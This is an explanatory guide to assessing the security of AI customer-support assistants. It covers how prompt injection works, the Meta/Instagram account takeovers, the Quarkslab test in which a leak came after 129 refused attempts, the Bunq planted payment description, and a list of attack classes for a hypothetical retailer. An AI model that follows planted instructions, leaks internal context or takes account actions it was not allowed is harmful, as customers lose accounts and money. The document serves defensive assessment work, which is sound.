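# How to design a security assessment for an AI support assistant

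## What an AI support assistant consists of and where attacks can enter

An AI support assistant is a program that uses a large language model to communicate with a company's customers in ordinary language, by chat, email or phone. A large language model is software that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a customer's question and the right background information, it usually produces a usable answer. Earlier support bots followed a fixed decision tree and failed when a customer said something the tree didn't cover. Newer assistants can handle free wording, and many can also take actions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes five such assistants at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, where they handle card deliveries, credit limits and debts, among other things.

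A security assessment of an AI support assistant examines what an attacker could make it do and which controls (the mechanisms and procedures that prevent, detect or limit an attack) are in place. The assessor first needs a map of the system that shows its parts, the order in which a message passes through them, and the points where text from outsiders can enter.

### Answering and acting

Some assistants only answer questions. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) describes one in live use whose model can give the answer attached to an FAQ entry, ask the customer for a missing detail, or pass the conversation to a person. Ordinary program code fetches the entries, limits how often the model may ask, and enforces the rules for handing over. An attacker who fully controlled the model could cause a wrong answer or a needless handover, and perhaps obtain some of the text the code had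 supplied for that turn, but could not move money.

An assistant that acts does so through tools. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request for software to do something, such as look up an order or pay a refund. Governments now treat AI that acts as a different security problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes AI that generates content for people to use from "agentic" AI that takes actions itself. It warns that each component of an agent, whether a tool, a data source or a memory store, gives attackers another way in. NIST, the US standards institute, is planning one set of security controls for language-model assistants and another for single agents, under the title *SP 800-53 Control Overlays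 for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (US agencies must now use the term "super intelligence" for AI).

A tool that only reads data can do damage too. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that researchers at the security company Zenity built a replica of a real customer-service agent, connected it to a test copy of a customer database, and got it to output complete records.

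### The example assistant

The example assistant in this report handles 40,000 support conversations a month for a fictional online retailer. Customers reach it by email and by web chat, where they may be signed in or anonymous. It has six tools, toward the low end of the 5 to 15 that Gupta and colleagues give as typical. It can search the help articles, read an order, pay a refund, change the email address on an account, email a transcript of the conversation, and hand the conversation over to staff.

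It pays 2,400 refunds a month. Of these, 2,100 (seven in every eight) are for $50 or less and go out automatically, without anyone at the retailer checking them first. A member of staff must approve each of the 300 larger refunds, which is about ten approvals a day.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a $32 lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back.

The channel a message arrives through determines how much the retailer knows about the sender. If the customer has signed in to web chat, the retailer's login system has already checked who they are, and the chat software can attach the right account number to everything that follows. An anonymous visitor has no account attached. An email's sender address can be forged, so the mail system has to verify it, and companies get this wrong. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes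 support assistants that treated the sender of a forged email as the account owner. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties in a few weekends for research on this and several other weaknesses.

Next, the assistant's software assembles the text the model will receive, called the context. It begins with the system prompt and a description of each tool, followed by the customer's message. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, in plain language, about the assistant's role, tone and rules. In the example assistant, one of these rules is that refunds above $50 need staff approval.

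A model on its own has no access to this retailer's current returns policy, so most support assistants use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and pastes the best matches into the context. In the example assistant, the search is one of the tools, so the model first outputs a tool call to find articles about broken goods, then another to read the customer's order. The retailer's staff write the articles, but customers can post public questions beneath them, and the search returns those questions too.

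The model cannot carry out any of these requests itself, because it only outputs text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in the details. The tool gateway is ordinary code between the model and the tools that allows or refuses each call. For a $32 refund call, the gateway can check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, that the lamp cost $32, and that the sum is below the limit for automatic payment. If the call passes, it goes to the business system, here the retailer's payment software, under the authority of an account called the acting identity. This may be the customer's account, a staff member's, or a service account belonging to the assistant, and the business system will permit whatever that account may do.

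The payment software's confirmation then returns to the context as more text, and the assistant's software sends the enlarged context to the model again. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents in general, which repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call. The chat window shows the answer, or the mail system sends it. A well-built assistant also keeps a record. Gupta and colleagues log the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call, and mask the sensitive fields.

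Handling the broken lamp case took four passes through the model, one each for the help articles, the order, the refund and the reply. By the last pass, the context contains text from the developer, the customer, the help articles, the order record and the payment software, as well as the model's own earlier output.

### Why instructions and data arrive as one text

A person can tell that the system prompt gives orders and that a delivery note on an order record is just a fact about a parcel, but the model receives the whole context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that inside the model there are no instructions and no data, only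 the next token. Developers put markers in the sequence to show where one part ends and another begins, and suppliers train models to give the developer's part more weight. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they work through the same next-token calculation, so neither reliably blocks them.

The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title shows what a barrier would look like. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a field meant for something like a surname, and a badly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. David C thinks they may never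 have one, and that designers should plan for a component that attackers can always confuse.

Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022 and covers two situations that differ in who the attacker is.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text to the assistant. The attacker may want to obtain the system prompt or other private material in the context, or to misuse the tools, as NIST (2025) points out for agents. Anyone with a browser can try this on the example assistant because anonymous chat doesn't require an account.

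In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content that the assistant reads, often while it works for somebody else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate request, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults, some of which the attacker controls. The attacker need never open a conversation, and NIST notes that the victim is in many cases the user. Choi and colleagues give a definition that makes the failure exact. Write *I* for the instructions in the context, *D* for the data and *A* for the attacker's text. Slightly simplified, the injection has worked when

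LLM(*I*, *D* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *D*)

that is, when the model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's words had stood among the instructions from the start.

An attack can enter through the description on a bank transfer, which the sender writes. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in the app of Bunq, a European digital bank. This is a vendor's own account, as the testers' company, Blue41, sells this kind of protection. The testers sent €0.02 with instructions in the description. When the account holder later asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description along with the rest, which let the testers deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

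An attacker's text can also do harm without containing instructions. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which the model treats an outsider's text as trustworthy data, such as the name of a message's sender, and then carries out its intended task using false information. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found a simple example of a similar problem in a support assistant whose search covered forum comments. The assistant repeated a made-up discount code from a comment and cited the company's own site as the source.

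It is hard to establish how often criminals use these attacks against live systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies defend hard against prompt injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had not bothered to try yet. The retailer cannot infer its own risk from the ranking or the incident count, so it has to examine its own system.

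### The entry and exit points of the example assistant

A public-facing assistant takes in more of this untrusted text than an internal one, as the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, also notes. The table marks each place where an outsider's text enters the example assistant or where an action or data leaves it.

| Point | Direction | What passes | Who writes or receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
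| Web chat message | In | Whatever the visitor types | A signed-in customer, or anyone at all |
| Incoming email | In | Sender's address, subject, body, quoted history | Anyone who knows the support address |
| Help article search | In | Articles and the public questions beneath them | Staff, and any customer who posts a question |
| Order record | In | Delivery note, gift message, carrier's remarks | The buyer and the carrier |
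| Reply | Out | Text, sometimes with order or account details | Whoever is in the chat or at the return address |
| Refund | Out | Money, up to $50 at a time without staff approval | The holder of the card or account credited |
| Change of account email address | Out | Control of the account, since password resets go to that address | The holder of the new address |
| Emailed transcript | Out | The conversation, with any order details in it | The holder of the address in the tool call |
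| Handover to staff | Out | The conversation so far | An employee with wider powers than the assistant |
| Request to the model | Out | The entire context, on every pass | The company that runs the model, if the retailer does not |

Of the entry points, a quick review would be most likely to miss the order record, because it comes from the retailer's own database and looks like internal data. Some of its fields hold text that a buyer or courier typed, as Bunq's transaction records did. Handover puts text that an attacker may have shaped in front of someone who can approve a $400 refund, but this exit is easy to overlook because it looks like the safe option.

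To estimate the possible harm, David C recommends assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. The retailer's 2,100 automatic refunds a month, at up to $50 each, come to at most $105,000. An attacker's total could be higher, because 2,100 is only the number of refunds that customers request. The $50 threshold limits the size of each payment, but nothing described so far limits how many the assistant can make.

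An attack has to connect an entry to an exit. Four entries and six exits make 24 pairs, too many to examine individually in depth, but many can be assessed together. For example, a tool gateway that blocks refunds on other people's orders will block them whether the instruction came from the chat window, an email, a help page or a gift message.

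## Why telling the model to be careful is not enough

The example assistant's system prompt addresses one of the most dangerous exits in that table by telling the assistant never to change the email address on another customer's account. If an assessor asked how the retailer prevents account theft, its staff might well cite that rule. A mass takeover of Instagram accounts and a security company's test of a support assistant, both in 2026, suggest how much protection such a rule offers.

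### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced that all Facebook and Instagram accounts would get AI support that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta had a sensible reason, since people locked out of their accounts had long had no human support, as Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports.

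The attackers asked the assistant to link a new email address to somebody else's account, received a code or reset link at that address, and used it to choose a new password. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people, or roughly 450 a day. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta notified at least that many people.

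Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives its count for that state as an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners. However, Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cite internal documents that list about 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, may explain much of the difference. Meta counted only people who had not switched it on, and Krebs (2026) reports that the attackers said their method failed against accounts that had it.

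Reporters and Meta give different accounts of the cause. Reuters reports that the attackers talked the chatbot into handing over access, which experts class as prompt injection. Krebs also describes attackers tricking the bot, and reports that Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared it to human support staff whom con artists talk into the same thing. Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It says a bug in a separate code path kept the system from properly checking whether the address a person gave matched the one on the account, so the system sent the link anyway.

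The published evidence fits Meta's claim of an ordinary bug rather well, though Meta has an obvious interest in that explanation, since it had just begun offering AI agents to businesses. The request in the video that 404 Media describes involves no trickery beyond a false claim to own the account. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, and faults Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that allowed account takeovers in one go. The two versions are also compatible, because the model passed on a request it should not have and no code stopped it.

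Schneier (2026) is harsher in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, concluding that there are many other such tactics, that nobody can block them as a class, and that language-model chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. He is right about the tactics if blocking them means recognising the attacker's wording. But every tactic that exploits this flaw has to end with a reset link going to an address that is not on the account, and code can block that without analysing the conversation.

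The system did not compare the email address it was given with the one on file. A better prompt could have asked the model to make that comparison but could not have guaranteed it. Suppose Meta had instructed the model to send reset links only to the address on file. If the software had not put that address in the context, the model would have had nothing to compare with the address the person gave. If the address was there, the model would have made the comparison by calculating likely next tokens from text that the attacker had partly written. It might have got this right nearly every time, but the code that sent the links would still have accepted any address it received, whether from a model that had made a mistake or from another program.

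### An assistant that refused 129 times

The assistant in the second case behaved much better. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) describes how testers from the security company Quarkslab attacked a customer's support assistant in its pre-production environment. The assistant refused every direct question about itself. The first 129 attempts varied a good deal in approach, but they all asked the assistant to disclose something about itself, and they all failed. The testers then switched to a different kind of request. The first one failed, but the second, attempt 131, got something back.

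Over more than 200 attempts in the exercise, the assistant disclosed its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and internal procedures written for support staff, but never its system prompt.

According to El Yadini, a rule in the system prompt acts on the question and leaves the answer unchecked. El Yadini recommends filtering the output before it reaches the customer and calls this the only reliable fix. That seems about right for tool calls and classifier results, which the system has to produce but the customer never needs to see. A more basic remedy for the staff procedures is to prevent the assistant from retrieving them, so that it cannot disclose them.

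A tester with a budget of 100 attempts could easily have found no leak at all, and the resulting report would have looked excellent.

### What counts as a control

A control must be a mechanism or procedure that an assessor can identify, and it must have an owner, the person or team responsible for keeping it working. "We take account security seriously" is not a control, because there is nothing to inspect and nobody to ask. A rule in the system prompt is a control if somebody is responsible for it, but it is a particular kind of control.

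A probabilistic control makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. System prompts, model training and most filters are probabilistic controls. With an enforced control, code or access rights determine the result, whatever the model outputs. Two-factor authentication was an enforced control in the Instagram case. The login system asked for a second proof of identity regardless of how the password had been changed or what the attacker had said to the assistant.

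Some controls can be either enforced or probabilistic, depending on how the developer builds them. A server that sends the customer only the field holding the final answer enforces the omission of all other fields. A filter that tries to recognise confidential wording inside the answer is probabilistic, because it will miss some of that wording.

An enforced control can still be wrong. "Enforced" means only that the model's output cannot change the control's result. At Meta, too, code was supposed to compare the email addresses, but it had a bug. Somebody has to test whether the result is right, and they need a precise statement to test.

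### Turning an instruction into a claim

A claim is a statement about a control, precise enough for a test or record to refute. Suppose the retailer says, "We tell the assistant never to change another customer's email address." The retailer can easily verify this by printing the system prompt, but an attacker could steal a hundred accounts and the statement would still be true. The assessor can make the claim more useful in five steps.

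The first step is to name the mechanism that blocks the action, which in the example assistant is the tool gateway. The gateway can get the signed-in customer's account from the login system and compare it with the account in the tool call. The engineers who maintain the gateway are responsible for this control. The claim is now that the tool gateway rejects calls to change another customer's email address.

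The condition "another customer" is clear enough when somebody has signed in to web chat, but an anonymous visitor or the sender of an email has no signed-in account to compare. The retailer has to decide how to handle these cases, and the safe decision is to refuse. So the gateway refuses the call unless the account it names is the one signed in to that chat.

The forbidden result should be something the assessor can look up in the business system, in this case a changed address on any other account. The assistant's reply is unreliable evidence, because the model can report a change that the gateway blocked or apologise for failing to make one that went through. The choice of result also mattered in the Quarkslab test. The assistant refused direct questions about itself throughout, so testing only for that would have found no failure, but internal data appeared in its reply at attempt 131.

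To test this claim, the tester sets up two accounts, signs in as one, and sends the gateway a call to change the address on the other. The claim is supposed to hold whatever the model outputs, so the tester can write the call by hand instead of looking for wording that fools the model. The tester then repeats this for anonymous chat and for email, and a single changed address refutes the claim. The tester also checks that customers can still change their own address, because a broken gateway that refused every call would otherwise pass.

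Last is the record. For every call, the gateway should store the time, the signed-in account, the account in the call and its decision. The finished claim is longer than the sentence the retailer started with:

The tool gateway rejects any call to change an account's email address unless that account is signed in to the web chat the call comes from. The model therefore cannot change any other account's address, whatever it outputs. For every call, the gateway records the signed-in account, the account to be changed, and its decision.

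Meta came close to this form when it promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would fix the check so that the system verifies an email address against existing account information before any password reset. The promise specifies a mechanism and a condition, so a tester can request a reset to an address that is not on the account and see whether a link arrives. Meta's earlier announcement that the issue was fixed gave outsiders much less to test. Whittaker mentions reports from the same week that the takeovers were continuing.

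Writing a claim out in full also makes its gaps easier to find. Suppose a signed-in customer asks about returns, and the help search returns a public question where an attacker has planted an instruction to change the account's email address. If the model follows the instruction, its call names the signed-in customer's account, so the gateway allows it. The customer loses the account even though the claim is still true. The retailer needs a second claim about how customers confirm changes to their own accounts.

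An assessor can support a claim with two kinds of evidence. Design evidence shows that a control, as built, would stop the attack. The result of the two-account test and a review of the gateway's code are both design evidence. Operating evidence shows that the control ran as intended in live use over a stated period. For this claim, it might be records showing that every address change in the account database during November matches a gateway entry in which the two accounts agree.

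The retailer needs both the two-account test and operating evidence. It could pass the test and the next day release a feature that reaches the account database without going through the gateway. Meta's bug was also in a separate code path. Operating evidence can be ambiguous, because a month with no refused calls may mean that nobody tried anything or that the check was not running. At Meta, routinely comparing reset addresses with account addresses could have exposed the abuse well before 31 May.

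### How much credit an instruction deserves

The retailer should keep the instruction in its prompt. It adds only a few words and takes effect at once, and most of the people it applies to are not attackers. If a customer asks the assistant to update her mother's email address, the assistant will usually explain that her mother has to sign in and do it herself. Without the instruction, the model is more likely to attempt the call, and the customer gets an error message when the gateway refuses. Fewer accidental calls also make the remaining refusals more worth investigating. The prompt can also cover rules that are very hard to write as code, such as being polite or not guessing at a delivery date.

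Instructions may also offer some resistance to deliberate attack. The system prompt stayed secret throughout the Quarkslab test, though the model's training may partly explain this.

The difficulty is that an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the instruction works 99 times in 100. If 100 honest customers a month ask for a change that it forbids, about one of them gets it by accident, and the retailer can probably put that right. For an attacker who tries *n* times, the chance of at least one success is

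1 − 0.99^*n*

if the tries are independent, and it passes one half at 69 tries. An instruction that works 999 times in 1,000 raises that number to 693, which is still within reach of a script. Among the example assistant's 40,000 conversations a month, a few hundred extra might not stand out. Real attackers may need fewer tries than the formula suggests, because they learn from their failures. Quarkslab's testers got their first leak by changing their approach after 129 refusals.

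Companies let support workers change account details although con artists sometimes fool them. But a careful company does not rely on instructions for its staff either, and its software won't open an account until the caller has passed an identity check. There is also reason to ask more of a model than of the human staff in Goldin's comparison. A trick that works on one employee may fail on the next, but an assistant's customers are usually all talking to the same model with the same prompt, so a method that works once will probably work again, as the Instagram attackers' method did for six weeks.

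How much weight the assessor should give an instruction therefore depends on what happens when it fails. An instruction may be all the retailer needs to set the assistant's tone or handle questions about opening hours. But if the email address on an account is changed, the customer can lose the whole account and may not notice until it is gone. For harm this serious, the assessor should imagine deleting the instruction from the system prompt and ask what would then stop the attack. If the retailer can't name anything, it is relying on the model alone.

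## Setting the scope and listing the attacks that apply

The claim about email addresses covers one attack on one tool. Before looking for other attacks, the assessor has to decide which system to assess, because a test result holds only for the version tested. If the retailer switches to a new model in December, the November results apply to an assistant that customers no longer use.

### Recording the system

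The assessor should build the inventory from the running system wherever possible. A design document may list six tools but omit a seventh that an engineer added last month for a trial, and only the live configuration will show it. For each account the assistant acts through, the assessor should export the permissions from each business system, since the account can often do far more than the assistant has ever used it for.

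| Item | Entry for the example assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | A model that an outside supplier runs, fixed to one dated version |
| System prompt | Version 31, with six tool descriptions, in use since 2 November 2026 |
| Channels | Web chat (signed in or anonymous); email, with attachments |
| Content sources | Help articles, the public questions beneath them, order records, earlier messages in the same conversation |
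| Data stores | Customer accounts, orders, the search index for help content, conversation logs. No memory carries over between conversations |
| Tools | Search help articles, read an order, pay a refund, change an account's email address, email a transcript, hand over to staff |
| Acting identities | The assistant's service account for all six tools; the approving employee's account for refunds above $50 |
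| Suppliers | The companies behind the model, the chat software, the email service and the payment software |
| Staff roles | Support staff, who take handovers and approve larger refunds; help editors; engineers who can change the prompt or the tool gateway |

Filling in the table revealed an entry point missing from the earlier map. Customers attach photos of damaged goods to their emails, and the model reads those photos. Attackers can hide instructions in images as well as in text. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, describes this route as mostly undefended.

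The identities used for tool calls are also a concern. One service account can read any order and change any customer's account, so only the gateway ties a tool call to the right customer.

The assessor also writes down what the assessment leaves out, why, and who covers it. The retailer excludes the model's training, which it cannot inspect, and the internal workings of the payment company, for which it must rely on the supplier's evidence. It leaves the accuracy of ordinary answers to its support quality team. The boundary should extend to the point where money moves, an account changes or data leaves the system. A boundary around only the model and its prompt would miss bugs like Meta's, which was in code outside the model.

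### Who might attack

An anonymous visitor needs only a browser. A signed-in customer has an account and real orders, and anyone can become one by making a small purchase. The author of content the assistant reads may be a customer who posts a question under a help article or a courier who adds a note about a delivery. A compromised supplier is a company whose systems an attacker has taken over, and an insider is an employee of the retailer who misuses the access their job requires.

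These attackers differ mainly in what they can control. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes four capabilities: querying a model, changing resources it reads, changing its training data and changing the model itself. Visitors and customers can send queries, and authors can change resources. The retailer trains nothing, so only a compromised model supplier could interfere with the training data or the model. An engineer at the retailer could rewrite the system prompt or switch off a check in the gateway, which fits none of the four capabilities neatly but may be the most dangerous.

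One person can also combine these positions. A fraudster might post a question under a help article, open an account to see how the assistant responds to the post, and then wait for other customers to ask about the same subject.

### What the public catalogues offer

The assessor can start from a published list of risks. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the risks its contributors think developers should address first. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement. For the 2026 edition, according to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and could classify 6,639 of them. The experts' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

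This weighting kept prompt injection in first place despite few recorded incidents. Practitioners ranked misinformation, which covers false output that looks credible, near the bottom. The incident data put it near the top, but it rose only from ninth to seventh. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third with support from both the vote and the data. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data could not overturn it. That seems sensible, since vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software that many companies use and would seldom include a flaw in one retailer's assistant.

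OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) covers models that act, while its LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application. The example assistant fits both descriptions. The agentic list includes two entries that are missing from the LLM list and that a support team particularly needs. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises them as abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, and exploitation of people's trust in an agent, for instance to get an unsafe approval.

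MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US research nonprofit MITRE, gives testers a better idea of how an attack unfolds than either list does. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics (what the attacker wants at each stage), about 101 techniques for achieving them, and 57 case studies. In one case from 2020, Microsoft's own security testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, and any single query would probably have looked harmless. They then looked for inputs that the copy mishandled and used those to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

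ATLAS also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, and a move to monthly releases. Assessors should therefore note which release they used. A new filter separates mature techniques from emerging ones, which helps because much of the catalogue concerns companies that train their own models.

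The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful for its vocabulary and for sorting attacks by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service, making it produce what the attacker wants, obtaining private information, or getting around restrictions on its use. Vassilev and colleagues do not intend the taxonomy to be exhaustive. It has little on tools because it dates from March 2025, when they described security research on agents as being at an early stage.

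These catalogues work poorly as test plans. A tester can't attempt "excessive agency", because it is a condition that makes other attacks worse. Prompt injection is a method that can lead to a stolen account, an undeserved refund or a leaked order, each of which may need a different control. A single attack can also fall under several entries. If a planted question makes the assistant email a customer's order details to a stranger, the retailer could classify the vulnerability under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

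Karagjaur's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, also argues that OWASP's LLM list is a collection of top risks, not a full threat model. Karagjaur drew 13 attack classes, with 24 variants, from 45 sources and arranged them around assets such as training data and model parameters. This arrangement suits a company that builds models, but a retailer has more reason to worry about refunds, accounts and order data, so it has to derive its own attack classes.

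### Eleven attack classes for the example assistant

An attack class is a group of attacks with the same entry point, mechanism and target, so that one control can address them all. The assessor can use that last condition to decide which classes to split or merge.

Suppose one signed-in customer asks for a refund on a stranger's order, and another falsely claims that her own lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. Both use web chat and the refund tool, but checking who owns the order stops only the first request, so the two belong in different classes. Attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in a delivery note or an email can share a class, because the assistant reads both while handling a case, and the same limits on its next tool call can contain the damage.

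The assessor works backwards from each exit in this way, then adds attacks that bypass the conversation or harm the service itself. One entry point in the table may cover several places where the same control would apply.

| | Attack class | Entry point | Target | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acting on someone else's account | Web chat, or email with a false sender | Refund and address-change tools | A customer loses an account, or a stranger triggers a refund |
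| 2 | Talking the assistant into an action outside policy | Web chat or email from a real customer | Refund tool | The retailer pays for goods that arrived intact |
| 3 | Instructions hidden in tickets, emails or attachments | Email, attachments, order notes, earlier messages | Any tool available in that case | The assistant does something the customer never requested |
| 4 | Reading another customer's data | Web chat or email | Order-reading tool | A stranger learns names, addresses and purchases |
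| 5 | Poisoned help content | Public questions, or an editor's account | Everyone who asks about that subject | Many customers get false information, or the assistant follows planted instructions |
| 6 | Sending data or deceptive messages out | Web chat or email | Transcript tool and email replies | Order details leave, or phishing arrives from the retailer's real address |
| 7 | Disclosure of hidden context | Web chat or email | System prompt, tool descriptions, internal text | The attacker learns limits and procedures that help with other attacks |
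| 8 | Unsafe output shown in a browser | Any text the model may repeat | The customer's or employee's browser | Code runs there, or the browser sends data to an outside address |
| 9 | Exhausting budget or capacity | Anonymous chat, long emails, planted text | Model bill and service capacity | The bill soars, or customers cannot get through |
| 10 | Supplier or credential compromise | A supplier's systems, a stolen key, an insider's access | Service account, model, gateway, logs | The attacker can bypass the assistant and its checks |
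| 11 | Winning a staff approval that should be refused | Refund request or handover text | The employee who approves | A refund above $50 goes to someone with no right to it |

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found weaknesses in real support assistants that fall into several of these classes, including mistaken identity, planted help content and misleading material shown to the employee who approves an action.

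Poisoned help content is a separate attack from hidden instructions because it lasts longer and reaches more people. A malicious email affects the case it arrives in, while a question posted under the returns article can affect every customer who asks about returns until somebody deletes it. Poisoned content also doesn't have to contain instructions, as the made-up discount code in a forum comment showed. The help editors, who can remove it, don't handle incoming email.

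Disclosure of hidden context can help attackers get around the assistant's controls. The example assistant's system prompt gives the $50 threshold for staff approval, so anyone who obtained it would know to claim $49 to avoid review. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. OWASP's 2026 list widened its entry on leaked system prompts to cover tool descriptions, policy text and other material that users should not see. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of this material and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

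The OWASP ranking does not measure safety. Unsafe output fell from fifth place to tenth, but Invicti attributes this to other risks becoming more urgent, and the entry's scope grew. A chat window may display a reply as part of a web page and automatically load any image the reply links to. The browser then contacts the address in the link, which can leak any conversation data the address contains. An employee who takes over the conversation may see the same reply in an internal window, where the browser has more access.

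The cost of an attack that exhausts the budget depends on how much work each message causes. The broken lamp case took four passes through the model. If an attacker kept a conversation going for 400 passes, it would cost at least as much as 100 such cases, and probably more, because the context gets longer with every pass. A few dozen of these conversations would barely change the monthly conversation count but would noticeably increase the bill.

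### Telling attacks from honest errors

An assistant can cost a company money without anyone attacking it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but did not get the reduction.

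In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. The case is weak evidence about language models because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. But a security assessment would miss this kind of failure, since no attacker was involved.

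Vassilev and colleagues draw the same boundary. Their taxonomy leaves out inaccuracy and other failures that involve no adversary. Quality failures and attacks need different tests. The quality team can ask the assistant a sample of ordinary questions and count the wrong answers, while a security tester looks for a single wording, however strange, that produces a harmful result. Misinformation ranked high in OWASP's incident data, so somebody at the retailer must do the quality testing, even though it falls outside this assessment.

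An innocent mistake can turn into an attack once people learn to reproduce it. Suppose the assistant misreads the returns policy and refunds a customer, who may have asked in good faith, for a lamp bought two years ago. If that customer posts the wording online and 200 others copy it to get money they know they are not owed, the retailer is dealing with the second class in the table. The quality team should therefore pass on any error that ended in a tool call, even if the customer meant no harm.

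### Finding missing classes and leaving some out

The list of eleven attack classes is a first draft, and the assessor should look for flaws in it before anyone designs controls from it. A good first check is whether every item in the inventory appears in at least one class. The conversation logs were missing at first. They contain customers' order details, and somebody with a stolen password could read them without contacting the assistant, so the assessor added them to the targets of credential compromise.

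The assessor can also check the list by pairing each of the five attackers with each of the four goals in the NIST taxonomy. Each of the 20 combinations needs either a class of attack or an explanation of why none applies. One combination is an author of content who wants to disrupt the service. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a short piece of planted text can give a model a long task to finish before it answers. The entry points for exhausting the budget therefore include planted text. Without this check, the assessor might have associated that attack only with people flooding the chat.

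The assessor then goes through the catalogues entry by entry and notes the matching class or why there is none. OWASP (2026) maps its LLM list to ATLAS, NIST's work and its own agentic list, which saves some cross-checking. The assessor also asks the support staff how customers cheated before the assistant existed. Someone who has handled refund claims for ten years will know tricks that no AI catalogue contains, and most of them will probably work in a chat window.

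The retailer can leave out an attack that has no entry point. For example, the agentic list includes attacks on messages between agents, but the example assistant exchanges messages with no other agent. The assessor records this reason and the change that would bring the attack back into scope, such as connecting the assistant to a courier's agent. Never having seen an attack is a much weaker reason to leave it out, because the retailer may not have been looking for it.

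The retailer may decide that a possible attack matters too little to include. For example, people may try to make the assistant write offensive or dangerous text unrelated to shopping. The retailer can't assume that these attempts will fail. Karagjaur tried 100 such prompts on Mistral Small 3.1, a model anyone can download, and found that 78% of the applicable ones produced harmful output, or 70% with the supplier's safety measure switched on. But someone who wants that text can get it from the downloaded model, and the retailer's assistant adds only the retailer's logo to a screenshot of it. The retailer can therefore justify leaving the attack out, provided that a named manager accepts the possible embarrassment and the decision covers only text. If the same conversation also produces a refund, the attack belongs back in the table.

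## Building the control matrix

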